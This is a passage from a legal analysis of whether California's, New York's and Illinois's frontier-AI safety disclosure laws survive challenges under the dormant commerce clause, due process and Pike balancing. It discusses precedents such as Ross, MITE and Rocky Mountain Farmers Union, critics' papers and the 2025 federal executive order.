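The acts provide for some future conflicts. California and New York let a company redact published documents where necessary to comply with "any federal or state law". If Texas banned publishing some technical detail, a company could leave it out and explain the omission as far as the law allowed. The Illinois General Assembly's version refers to "State law" with a capital "S", which may mean only Illinois law.

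All three states offer the option to follow a designated federal rule on incident reports, which also helps their case. Illinois goes further by allowing a designated federal standard to replace its whole act. That standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the other two states do not impose this condition.

These provisions reduce duplication, since one federal reporting rule could replace three state ones, but only if a suitable federal rule exists. A developer that breaks that rule also violates the state act. The provisions also would not stop a fourth state from passing an inconsistent law. But a court considers the law being challenged, and it would be odd to strike down three compatible laws because another legislature might pass an incompatible one. Gorsuch told producers who wanted a uniform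 national rule to ask Congress for it.

### A market too large to leave

The pork producers could have stopped selling in California, but Kavanaugh considered that unrealistic because the state accounted for 13% of the country's pork consumption. The equivalent share for AI is probably higher. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). A developer that wants to compete nationally cannot easily give up that many customers.

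Gorsuch rejected this as a reason to strike down a law because accepting it would give voters in large states less power over sales in their own stores than voters in small states have, which he thought inconsistent with the equal sovereignty of the states. Only Thomas and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is a respectable argument for the AI laws but not a holding.

A pork producer that stops selling in California no longer has to comply with Proposition 12. A developer can likewise avoid the RAISE Act if it blocks New Yorkers from using its model and does no work on it in the state, provided nobody else runs the model there. Kedem and Mezzina both mentioned geofencing, which blocks users by location, as a way for companies to separate one state from the rest. They doubted that it would work for models whose developers release the weights, since anyone can copy and reuse the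 weights.

Read literally, SB 53 would still apply to a company that blocked Californians from using its models, because the definition of a frontier developer does not require any link to the state. The act would then bind companies that do not want to do business in California, which is what troubled Roberts about Proposition 12. Four justices considered that a substantial burden, and Barrett agreed with them that the complaint had alleged one. The conduct-based reading would avoid this problem because the act would not apply to a company with no models or conduct connected to the state.

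### Training and internal use

The comparison with pork is weakest for models that only a company's own staff use. SB 53's framework and summary duties extend to these models, whereas Proposition 12 has no effect until someone offers the meat for sale in California. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues more broadly that AI has a different connection to interstate commerce than pork does, and SB 53's coverage of internal models is the best example.

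The territorial problem arises if SB 53 also covers the Austin company's stronger in-house model, which never leaves Texas and is not for sale. It does not arise for a company that trains and uses its models in San Francisco, since a state may regulate what people do within its own territory.

Defenders could reply that California only requires companies doing business there to disclose their risks and does not regulate the training itself. Gorsuch's list of ordinary laws with effects in other states included securities requirements and charitable registration, which also oblige outsiders to provide information. But those rules typically apply because someone sells securities or asks for donations in the state, and the in-house model involves no such transaction. Kedem thought a state would still be vulnerable to challenge if it used a company's registration or employees in the state as a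 pretext for regulating its conduct elsewhere. Selling Californians a different model is only a slightly stronger connection than registration or employees.

The danger to Californians is another possible link. A model that escapes or is stolen from a data center in Texas could do harm in Los Angeles. *Ross* itself quoted a 1911 decision under which a state's power to prosecute acts committed elsewhere can depend on whether they cause, or are intended to cause, harm inside the state. But a developer violates SB 53 by failing to publish or report, even if its model never hurts anyone. And if a mere risk to Californians were enough, the state could regulate every powerful model in the world.

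Section 1425 largely spares New York this problem. Illinois shares California's difficulty, because its framework and summary duties have no such limit.

A successful challenge on this point would not necessarily invalidate all of California's law. Section 5(a) of SB 53 provides that if one application of the act is invalid, the others remain in effect. A court could excuse the Austin company from reporting on its in-house model and still require a framework for the model it sells in California.

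## The view that these laws reach too far

Some critics argue that the Constitution leaves states little or no room to govern how companies elsewhere develop AI, even if those companies sell to the state's residents. Their argument would exempt more than a single in-house model.

Five papers make most of this case, and several have authors or sponsors with a stake in it. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote the memo *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the American Innovators Network, which campaigns for small technology companies, or "Little Tech".

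Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, wrote or co-wrote the other three. He wrote The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* alone and the R Street Institute article with Adam Thierer, a fellow there. He then proposed a new constitutional theory in *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He also wrote a policy brief with Perault and Ramaswamy in November 2025, so the five papers are less independent of one another than they look.

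### Rules on building models and duties to disclose

Much of this criticism is about bills that never became law in that form. Perault and Ramaswamy published their paper on September 2, 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and did not discuss that bill. They criticized the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and AB 1018, a California bill that would have made developers test for discriminatory effects. Arnold & Porter's lawyers did not discuss any actual AI law. Frazier's Cato paper covers New York's act and the vetoed SB 1047. Of these critics, only Frazier and Thierer, in their R Street article, criticized the enacted New York and California laws together, and they conceded that both were "more moderate than their previous iterations".

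A rule about how to build a model raises harder constitutional problems than a rule that a company describe what it did.

| What the critics object to | Where they found it | In the three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against unreasonable risk, and a possible bar on release | RAISE Act, June 2025 | No |
| A "kill switch" | SB 1047 | No |
| Tests for discriminatory effects | AB 1018 | No |
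| Outside audits | SB 1047, AB 1018 | Illinois only, to check compliance with the framework and transparency duties |
| Duties triggered by training in other states | RAISE Act, June 2025 (cost of training) | Yes (computing operations) |
| Published safety documents | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes |

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in that framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, and then releases one in Texas, it could owe California a penalty. The law would then affect what the company builds and sells outside California, although the company wrote the promise and can change it.

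### Regulating conduct in another state

Frazier wrote in The Regulatory Review that "no state has the authority to project its laws into another." His evidence includes lawmakers' remarks about their own bills. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, said it would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe" from extreme risks. Frazier calls this attitude a "savior complex" and treats such remarks as a tacit admission that the state is regulating beyond its borders.

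A state attorney general who argued for the unlimited reading would give him more evidence of this kind, because the act's purpose would then openly include preventing deaths in Ohio and France. But wanting to protect people in Ohio is different from regulating them, and whether California may count their safety as a benefit is a separate question.

Perault and Ramaswamy give a better example, a developer that trains its model in Washington State and never does business in California. AB 1018 would have bound that developer because the bill had no clause limiting its scope. SB 53, read literally, would bind it for the same reason, so the objection stands until a court adopts the conduct-based reading.

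Arnold & Porter's lawyers thought states were on "relatively firm ground" when regulating AI that companies develop, deploy or sell inside the state. To regulate development or testing elsewhere, they thought, a state would probably need some link to its own territory. They gave the hypothetical example of a North Dakota law that regulated the development of AI applications anywhere because of the state's interest in "safe" AI, and said it could be vulnerable. They added that a company's having a few employees or some business in the state might not be enough if its out-of-state work had only minimal effects there.

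As an example, they cited a 2015 appeals court decision that barred California from applying a law to sales in other states. The law gave artists a royalty when someone resold their work. The enacted AI laws resemble the royalty law only in marginal cases, such as the Austin company's in-house model. A company that builds its model in San Francisco, or sells it to Californians from Austin, has the kind of link to the state that the memo calls for.

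Perault and Ramaswamy also object to disclosure itself, pointing out that the RAISE Act would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about policies that people outside New York devised and carried out. The enacted laws do this too, and this is probably the only one of their complaints about out-of-state conduct that applies to all three without qualification. But the objection is too broad, because it would also apply to the state securities rules that *Ross* treated as ordinary.

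Their point about a developer's indirect customers is stronger. Suppose a developer outside New York releases a model, and another company uses it to build a service that it offers to New Yorkers. The model is then "deployed" or "operating" in New York, and the original developer may have duties there even though it never dealt with anyone in the state. The 2026 amendment kept the clause that causes this problem. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer could face liability even if its license forbade use in New York, because users can easily get around such a ban.

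A developer that has published its model's weights can't cut off a customer who breaks its terms, as it could if it sold access only through its own servers. Arnold & Porter considered a very similar case, a law that applies whenever a tool is "used" in the state through consumer activity the developer does not control, and thought it more open to challenge. So for open-weight models, section 1425 may not protect New York as well as its drafters hoped. A court could solve most of the problem by requiring the developer itself to have directed the model toward New York, though the word "operating" makes that a strained reading.

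### One model for every state

Frazier's second argument is that companies cannot divide the months-long training of a frontier model by state, so a change in training that one state demands alters the model for users in every state. In the R Street Institute article, he and Thierer wrote that even the richest laboratories could not afford to train a model to two standards, let alone 50. They compared a small change in training to using salt instead of sugar in cookies.

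Frazier relies most here on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, when freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains and put them back together on the other side of Arizona, or run short ones the whole way. The Supreme Court accepted that Arizona was acting for safety and that Congress had not regulated train length, but it struck down the law because train length, if regulated at all, needed a single national rule. Frazier argues that the same is true of frontier AI, and that without a national rule the most restrictive state's law will apply to everyone.

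*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that a company must now prove, not just assume, that tailoring its service to each state is infeasible. In the early years of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, partly because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, websites could locate their users and change what they offered from state to state.

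Knowing where users are helps with chatbots and apps, since a company can change filters or features for one state without retraining anything. It does not answer Frazier's claim about training, because the company would still have only one set of weights. *Paxton* was also a free speech case, so it applies to the commerce clause only by analogy.

The better reply is that none of the three laws requires a particular kind of model, so a company can train one model and write the documents each state requires. New York's act does not require developers to get a license, and it sets no standard that the weights have to meet. Frazier wrote in the Cato paper that governing frontier AI means deciding "who can develop leading models and how and when", which would be a fair description of a licensing scheme but not of this act. A developer can send a report within 72 hours without changing the model,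 whereas Southern Pacific had to take its trains apart to obey Arizona's law.

The argument would be strong if two states made contradictory demands about training, but the three enacted laws do not. For example, if one state required developers to remove all virology from their training data and another forbade them to remove any, no single model could satisfy both.

Frazier and Thierer also cite Governor Hochul's boast that the RAISE Act set the "national standard". She may be right in practice, but *Ross* allows a state's rules to have influence beyond its borders. On frontier safety, Frazier and Thierer seem to object more to states writing the rules than to the rules' content, since they want Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, set guidelines similar to New York's and California's.

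### Costs, benefits and small companies

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that, under Pike balancing, these laws impose heavy burdens and achieve little. They argue that compliance is harder for a start-up, which may not have a lawyer, than for a large company with hundreds. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also worry that work on catastrophic risks would draw a small company's staff away from more ordinary safety problems that affect more people.

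The enacted laws avoid most of this by exempting small companies from most duties. A start-up doesn't owe even a transparency report until it trains a frontier model. Suppose it rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so a start-up that can fund the training can probably afford to publish the report.

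Start-ups that modify someone else's model have more reason to worry. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model could arguably become a frontier developer, because the count of operations includes the original training run. Its duties would be light, however, and the main penalty clauses would not apply to it.

Arnold & Porter's memo is more useful to a court because the lawyers tried to work out which burdens still count after *Ross*. They concluded that compliance costs alone would not be enough, and named four features that might be. The enacted laws have few of these features.

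| A challenge has a better chance if… | The enacted laws |
|---|---|
| a company cannot avoid the law by leaving the state | New York: it can, unless others run the model there. California and Illinois: doubtful on a literal reading |
| a company cannot keep a separate product for the state | True of the weights, but the laws do not require a different model |
| a company cannot pass the cost on to customers | Unlikely for large developers, which have revenue above $500 million |
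| customers in other states bear a disproportionate share | Nothing in the laws has this effect |

The first feature gives developers their best argument, but that argument again depends on the laws' scope. Perault and Ramaswamy argue the second feature differently. They say a company could not comply by publishing a statement about risks in only one state, because the laws require an account of the model's risks in general. That is true only if the laws cover harm outside the state. Under the in-state reading, a company could limit its catastrophic-risk assessment to dangers inside California. The critics' argument therefore relies on the same broad meaning of "people" that defenders of the unlimited reading want.

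On the third feature, they note that all the leading developers offer free versions, so there is "simply no price to raise". But those companies also have paying customers. The memo expresses uncertainty about how a court would treat a product that is entirely free, such as an open-weight model. It suggests the developer might have to show that it could not switch to advertising or a paid version.

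As for benefits, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the RAISE Act did not include "a single provision that strengthens protections" against harmful uses of AI, so a malicious developer could follow every procedure and still sell a dangerous product. This seems inconsistent with the June 2025 text, which they had just quoted as requiring "appropriate safeguards". It better fits the amended act, which no longer has that requirement. The act now costs developers less and offers less protection, so the amendment weakened both their argument about costs and New York's argument about benefits.

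Charlie Bullock gave the main reply for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). He regards the claim that these laws will not make anyone safer as a policy judgment, which New York's legislators rejected by a large majority, and he thinks a federal court is unlikely to overrule them. He also points out that the justices in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's cantaloupe rule from safety legislation, a field in which they had long accepted local regulation.

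Perault and Ramaswamy discuss *Ross* at length, so Bullock is too dismissive when he says that people who make the Pike argument often ignore the decision or cite only the dissent. They even concede more than they need to by attributing the finding of no substantial burden to a majority, as Arnold & Porter's lawyers also do. That finding had only four votes, which a developer's lawyer would surely emphasize. But Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the dissent when they say the four dissenters would have struck down California's pork law, because those justices only wanted to send the case back.

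Even with a better count of votes, a challenge would be difficult. Courts rarely accepted Pike claims before *Ross*, as the memo acknowledges, though they often let the challenger gather evidence before ruling on the claim. That could matter to a company hoping for a settlement.

### Due process and the equality of states

A challenger who loses under the commerce clause can try other parts of the Constitution. William Jay, one of the appellate lawyers on the a16z panel, thought the due process argument had the most case law behind it. He imagined Idaho fining anyone who travels from Virginia to England and drinks a pint there. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so the fine would take the traveler's property without due process.

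The best-known modern case is *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore bought a new BMW in Alabama and later learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. BMW had a policy of not telling dealers about repairs costing up to 3% of a car's price, which many states allowed. An Alabama jury awarded Gore $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by about 1,000 repainted cars sold nationwide. Alabama's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million.

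The U.S. Supreme Court held that even the smaller sum was grossly excessive. Justice Stevens wrote that Alabama could punish BMW to protect Alabama consumers, but not to change what the company lawfully did in other states.

*Gore* helps a developer with no link to the state imposing the penalty. If a Texas company does nothing in California and sells nothing to Californians, a California penalty for not publishing a framework would look much like an attempt to change the company's lawful conduct in Texas, which has not enacted a law like SB 53. The case helps less if the company sells its model in California, because California would be punishing it for not providing documents the state requires of companies in its market.

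The decision might also limit the size of a penalty. Suppose a company fails to report an attack that killed 60 people in Ohio, and California asks for a larger fine because so many died. The company could cite *Gore* and argue that California is punishing it for harm in Ohio. California would answer that the deaths only show how serious the failure to report was. A judge could accept that the deaths count toward the threshold and still hesitate to use them to set the fine.

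*Gore* has limits as a precedent, too. It concerned a jury's award of punitive damages, which none of the AI laws provides for. Stevens also relied partly on *Healy*, the beer case that the Court later read narrowly in *Ross*.

Frazier's appeal to the equality of the states is broader. In The Regulatory Review, he argues that when New York sets rules for the whole country, it disenfranchises millions of Americans who cannot vote there. He draws the principle from several constitutional clauses, including the Privileges and Immunities Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, but admits that its foundations "remain unsettled". In the footnotes to his September 2025 testimony to a House committee, he cited scholars who report doubts about the doctrine and one, Mark Rosen, who takes the opposite view.

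The complaint about voting also applies to Proposition 12, since farmers in Iowa had no vote on it. California still kept its pork rules, so the complaint is not enough to defeat a law. It is fairer when a law covers companies that have not chosen to enter the state's market.

Frazier tries to give these ideas a firmer basis with the obstruction doctrine, which he builds on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland, and Oregon had approved it. Washington State refused because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Brandeis held that the state was preventing competition, not promoting safety, and that its refusal defeated the purpose of federal spending on highways.

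Frazier takes three tests from the opinion, under which a state law is unconstitutional if it closes off a national market, splits up a subject that needs one national rule, or hinders an established federal effort. He thinks New York's act fails the second test and that SB 1047 would have failed the first.

Frazier anticipates the objection that *Buck* is itself a dormant commerce clause case, so relabeling it does not exempt it from *Ross*. He answers that the Court in *Ross* questioned whether judges can weigh moral benefits against economic costs, but left the older rules on market access and uniformity in place. That is partly right, since the Court did not overrule the railroad and trucking cases. But Justice Gorsuch treated those cases as a distinct group about obstacles to interstate transport. A duty to publish a document is very different from a ban on a bus line, and New York has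 not barred anyone from offering a model. Frazier also says the doctrine needs "a far denser evidentiary foundation", because each test rests on a handful of cases. A trial judge is unlikely to adopt the doctrine in its current form.

### The federal executive's position

The International Center for Law & Economics drew a different lesson from *Ross*, arguing that if courts will no longer police state laws with effects elsewhere, Congress and the executive branch must do so. President Trump took up part of that task on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

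The president asserted in the order that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The first ground he listed for a challenge was that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

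The order does not mention SB 53. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's, for its ban on algorithmic discrimination. An earlier draft was harsher. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the draft objected to recent laws in both California and Colorado, and that another journalist had noticed a resemblance between its litigation plan and a16z's commerce clause paper. Bullock identified the California law as SB 53 and noted that the draft dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version omits both the criticism of SB 53 and the dismissal of catastrophic risk. Bullock thought the change lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

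Other parts of the order could still reach it. Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Both instructions fit a law about publishing and reporting better than the interstate-commerce language does. The legislation he wants from Congress would make exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but not for catastrophic risk. The Governor of California's press release *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) counted the state's laws on frontier models and catastrophic harm among those under threat.

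An executive order cannot repeal a state law. As Bullock explains, Congress can override state AI laws by statute, but the president can only tell federal officials to sue, withhold money or write rules within the powers they already have. A judge would apply the same commerce clause precedents to a case brought by the task force as to one brought by a developer.

Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal in July 2026 again singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed. That August, the Justice Department backed Elon Musk's company xAI in its court challenge to a different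 kind of state law, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

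## Whether a state may count lives saved elsewhere as its own interest

A court that reaches Pike balancing compares a law's burden on interstate commerce with its "putative local benefits". Costs to companies anywhere in the country can count as a burden, but the benefits have to be local. If a developer's safety framework prevents an attack that would have killed 60 people in Ohio, the court may not count those lives as a benefit of California's law. So even if a state establishes the unlimited reading of its law, that reading may not help it defend the law against the constitutional challenge.

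### The bid for Chicago Rivet

The main authority is a corporate takeover case. In January 1979 MITE, a Delaware corporation run from Connecticut, offered $28 a share, about $4 above the market price, for all the stock of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company. Illinois required a bidder to notify the state and the target company 20 business days before an offer took effect. During that time the bidder could not put its offer to the shareholders, but the target's managers could speak to them freely. The Illinois secretary of state could also call a hearing, with no deadline for finishing it, and had to block any offer he found inequitable. MITE went ahead without complying and asked a federal court to stop Illinois from enforcing the law.

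The U.S. Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Justice White gave two reasons under the commerce clause, but a majority of the Court joined only one of them.

Four justices thought the law directly regulated sales between people outside Illinois. About 27% of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in the state, but the law could have blocked a bid for a company with no Illinois shareholders if the company was incorporated and had its headquarters there. Justice Gorsuch distinguished this plurality reasoning in *Ross*.

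Five justices held that the law also failed Pike balancing. Illinois said it was protecting investors. White agreed that it could protect its own investors, but wrote that "the State has no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders". He found "nothing to be weighed in the balance" to sustain the law to the extent that it burdened sales elsewhere. Justice Powell, the fifth vote, joined this part of the opinion because its reasoning left states some room to regulate takeovers.

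Brannon Denning (2023), a law professor, concludes in the *Cato Supreme Court Review* that Pike balancing survived *Ross* but the broad rule against extraterritorial effects did not. This makes the majority's reason in *MITE* the more important of the two. Chief Justice Roberts cited *MITE* in *Ross* to show that the balancing test can defeat a law that neither discriminates nor concerns transport. A developer's lawyer would quote White's sentence about shareholders and argue that it applies equally to people in other states, such as Ohio.

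The comparison with the Illinois takeover law is imperfect because that law protected outsiders at their own expense. A shareholder in Ohio who wanted to sell at a premium could lose the chance if an Illinois official thought the offer unfair, and Justice White counted that loss among the law's burdens. By contrast, nobody in Ohio loses anything when a developer reports an attack to California.

Illinois could also show little benefit to its own residents. Federal law already gave shareholders most of the same protections. The Illinois act also exempted a company's bid for its own shares, so Chicago Rivet could make a rival offer of $30 without complying. Congress has not passed a comparable disclosure law for frontier AI.

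Five years later, in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the same objection to an Indiana takeover law. That law covered only companies incorporated in Indiana that had a substantial number of shareholders there. This gave Indiana enough of a stake to pass a law that also affected outsiders. Under *MITE*, protecting outsiders cannot by itself justify a burden on interstate commerce, so California, New York and Illinois each need a local interest that justifies any burden their AI laws impose.

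### Residents' own safety

A model capable of killing people in Ohio can usually kill people in California as well, so California has an obvious local interest in regulating it. How much the state's case weakens when deaths elsewhere are excluded depends on the disaster. Suppose SB 53 costs developers $50 million a year, and a judge values each life at $10 million. A pandemic that killed a million Americans would kill about 115,000 Californians if the deaths followed population. Counting only those Californians, the act's benefits would match its cost if it lowered the annual probability of such a pandemic by 1 in 23,000. Counting all Americans, a reduction of 1 in 200,000 would be enough. An Illinois act with the same cost would need a reduction of about 1 in 7,400 if only Illinois lives counted.

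Judges are unlikely to do this calculation, and nobody knows how much a published framework lowers the risk. But excluding people outside the state makes California's case roughly nine times weaker. The law would probably still pass Pike balancing, because its benefits can be smaller than its burden as long as the burden isn't *clearly* excessive.

A developer would argue that such benefits are guesswork. White called the benefits of the Illinois takeover law largely speculative, though mainly because federal law already provided them. Courts have been more willing to accept laws that guard against uncertain physical dangers. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on imported baitfish, accepting that a state may guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" that might prove negligible. The pork producers in *Ross* conceded something similar about health risks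 from goods sold in a state.

The closest precedent for a danger that crosses state lines is *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California had set out to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of its transport fuel by 10% by 2020, and it scored each fuel on the emissions from producing, transporting and burning it. One kind of Midwestern corn ethanol had a default score of 98.4, against 88.9 for Californian ethanol made by the same basic process. The trial judge thought California was improperly taking responsibility for emissions all over the world.

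A divided appeals court disagreed. Judge Gould wrote that California "may regulate with reference to local harms" by rewarding companies that make less harmful products for its market. A fuel's emissions, wherever they occurred, would damage California through rising seas and drought. Judge Murguia thought the ethanol rules discriminated against other states, but she too accepted that reducing emissions served a local purpose. Gould also held that a state may require outside producers to report on their methods before they sell there. SB 53 imposes a similar requirement on an Austin company that releases a model to Californians.

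In *Rocky Mountain*, the emissions were in other states, but the harm that Gould credited was in California. He mentioned that people worldwide would suffer if nobody cut emissions, but he did not base the decision on that. The case therefore supports a state only when it acts against a distant cause of harm to its own people. That reasoning applies well to a pandemic or a self-spreading cyberattack, but poorly to a nerve agent released in Houston.

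The case also predates *Ross* and never settled how the costs and benefits compare. The appeals court sent that question back to the trial judge. In 2019 the appeals court vacated a later judgment on the oil refiners' claims against the first versions of the standard, and the trial court then dismissed those claims in its *Order Dismissing, As Moot, Plaintiff's Claims*.

*Oregon-Washington Railroad & Navigation Co. v. Washington* (1926), which Gould discussed, is a better analogy for disasters confined to another state. In the 1920s Washington State barred alfalfa hay from areas infested with the alfalfa weevil unless it came in sealed containers. The state's director of agriculture had established that the insect lived throughout Utah and in large parts of five other states. The Supreme Court found no violation of the commerce clause, but it struck down the rule because it conflicted with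 a federal statute.

California can treat deaths in Houston as evidence of what a model on sale in Fresno can do, just as Washington could take an interest in Utah's weevils without caring about Utah's farmers. An incident report then benefits Californians even if every victim was a Texan, so the definition can count people everywhere while the justification remains local. This is probably the best answer to *MITE*, and it is strongest for incident reports, where the in-state and unlimited readings differ most. The argument offers the state little support if the dangerous model was never available in California, or if its developer has already withdrawn it everywhere.

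### Harm that starts inside the state

A state can also claim an interest in keeping people within its borders from harming outsiders. California's highest court used a version of this argument in *Diamond Multimedia*, the share-price case. In a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, the court conceded that under *MITE* California could not weigh the protection of nonresident shareholders against a burden on interstate commerce. But it held that the state's interest in preventing fraud and protecting the integrity of capital markets clearly outweighed any indirect burden on sales elsewhere. Protecting that interest also benefited investors in other states.

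California is well placed to make this argument about AI because so many developers are there. If a San Francisco company misleads the public about whether its model can help build a weapon, the misconduct occurs in California wherever the weapon is used. New York and Illinois have a weaker claim. Either could say it wants to stop someone within its borders from using a model to attack Ohio. But if a customer in Dallas uses an Austin company's model to attack Houston, the attack is not an export from Illinois just because the model is also sold in Chicago.

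Some case law weighs against letting a state count lives saved elsewhere as its own interest. In *C & A Carbone v. Clarkstown* (1994), a New York town required local waste to pass through one privately run transfer station. The town argued, among other things, that this kept the waste away from disposal sites elsewhere that might harm the environment. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, the Supreme Court replied that such a purpose would extend the town's police power beyond its borders. Taken literally, that would stop a state from justifying rules for its own companies by the harm they do elsewhere.

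Courts probably would not take the remark that far. The Court struck down the ordinance mainly because it discriminated in favor of a local business. States also routinely let outsiders sue over defective products made within their borders, as the *Diamond Multimedia* majority pointed out. Still, a state that relied only on this interest would invite a dispute over *Carbone* that it could avoid by discussing its own residents first.

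### Moral concern for outsiders

Californians may simply object to selling or buying a product whose maker has not taken precautions against killing people in Ohio. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about whether a state may act on such an objection, and the case did not resolve the question.

The federal government argued that a state may not count lives saved elsewhere as its own interest. Its lawyers told the appeals court that Proposition 12 aimed to prevent cruelty in other states and that California had identified no in-state harm, according to Agri-Pulse's *US supports NPPC/AFBF lawsuit challenging Calif. animal cruelty law*. In the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar applied White's phrase to California, writing that it "has no legitimate interest in protecting" animals outside its borders, as Agri-Pulse's *US backs AFBF, NPPC in Proposition 12 Supreme Court case* reports.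 In her view, voters in the states that raise the pigs should decide what counts as cruel.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not adopt that position, but no majority rejected it either. Writing for three justices, Gorsuch noted that the pork producers had conceded that a state may ban goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labor, wherever they were made. He described the law as serving the "moral and health interests" of people in California. On this account, the law benefits California shoppers who want no part in the practice, and that benefit is local even if all the pigs are raised in other states.

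Justice Kavanaugh, alarmed by where this could lead, asked whether a state could refuse fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or goods from companies that do, or do not, pay for their employees' abortions. Chief Justice Roberts would have sent the case back without deciding whether moral objections count as local benefits.

Concern for human lives is easier to defend than most of Kavanaugh's examples. It also doesn't replace one state's morals with another's, because Ohio has no policy against protecting its residents from poisoning. But while a moral objection to a product fits a model that Californians can buy, it fits poorly when an Austin company keeps the model in-house, because no Californian takes part in its use.

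Given the votes in *Ross*, a state that stresses its voters' concern for people elsewhere might persuade Justices Barrett, Gorsuch and Thomas that a court cannot weigh the law's benefits at all, and the challenger would then lose. The other justices could give that concern little or no weight, so a sensible state would lead with its residents' safety and then add the moral argument.

### Would the in-state reading be safer in court?

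A judge worried by *MITE* could hold that "people" in SB 53 means people in California, so that the act is not meant to protect anyone else. Under the principle of constitutional avoidance, California courts prefer an interpretation that avoids serious constitutional questions if the text reasonably allows one. This is the most respectable constitutional argument for the in-state reading, but it works only if the narrower meaning removes the constitutional doubt, and here it would remove very little.

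The in-state reading would hardly change the burden, since a company would write almost the same framework and would avoid only the rare report on a disaster confined to other states. But California would lose information about a model that its own residents use. The state could therefore end up with a slightly worse balance of burden and benefit.

Whatever definition of "people" a court adopted, the more serious constitutional problem would remain, which is whom the act binds. Read literally, SB 53 would still cover a Paris company with no users in California and an Austin company's in-house model. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expected AI laws to be less vulnerable under Pike when their effects inside the state are substantial compared with those outside, for example because they expressly apply only to conduct in that state. That supports the conduct-based reading, and a judge who narrows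 the act to save it should do so by limiting whom it binds.

*MITE* shows that a court can disregard a law's benefits to outsiders without redefining the law's terms. White gave the protection of nonresidents no weight and then considered the state's other interests. A judge could likewise give no weight to lives saved in Ohio and ask whether the safety of Californians justifies making a company publish a framework and send reports. If it does, the judge has no serious constitutional doubt to avoid and can give "people" its ordinary meaning.

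A developer might also object under the due process clause. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that the clause bars punitive damages for lawful conduct in other states but places only minimal limits on civil liability for the same conduct. A duty to report deaths is milder than either. This reasoning does not help a state with no connection to the developer, but that state's problem is again the developer's location, not the victims'.

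The strongest case for narrowing the law would be an unusual one in which an Austin company's model causes a disaster in Dallas, the company immediately withdraws the model everywhere, and Illinois seeks a penalty because no report arrived within 72 hours. Illinois would have trouble identifying a benefit to its residents. Even then, a court could refuse to apply the act to those facts without changing the definition for other cases. SB 53's severability clause expressly provides for this in California.

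Only a state's own courts can interpret its statutes authoritatively, but a developer would probably bring a constitutional challenge in federal court. The federal judges could guess what "people" means or, on appeal, ask the state's highest court, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Sullivan*.

### Deaths abroad

If the victims are in Germany, the state also has to consider Congress's power over foreign commerce, where courts are stricter with states than they are on interstate commerce. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local property tax on Japanese shipping containers that Japan already taxed in full. The Court considered both the risk of double taxation and whether the tax would keep the federal government from speaking with "one voice" in foreign trade.

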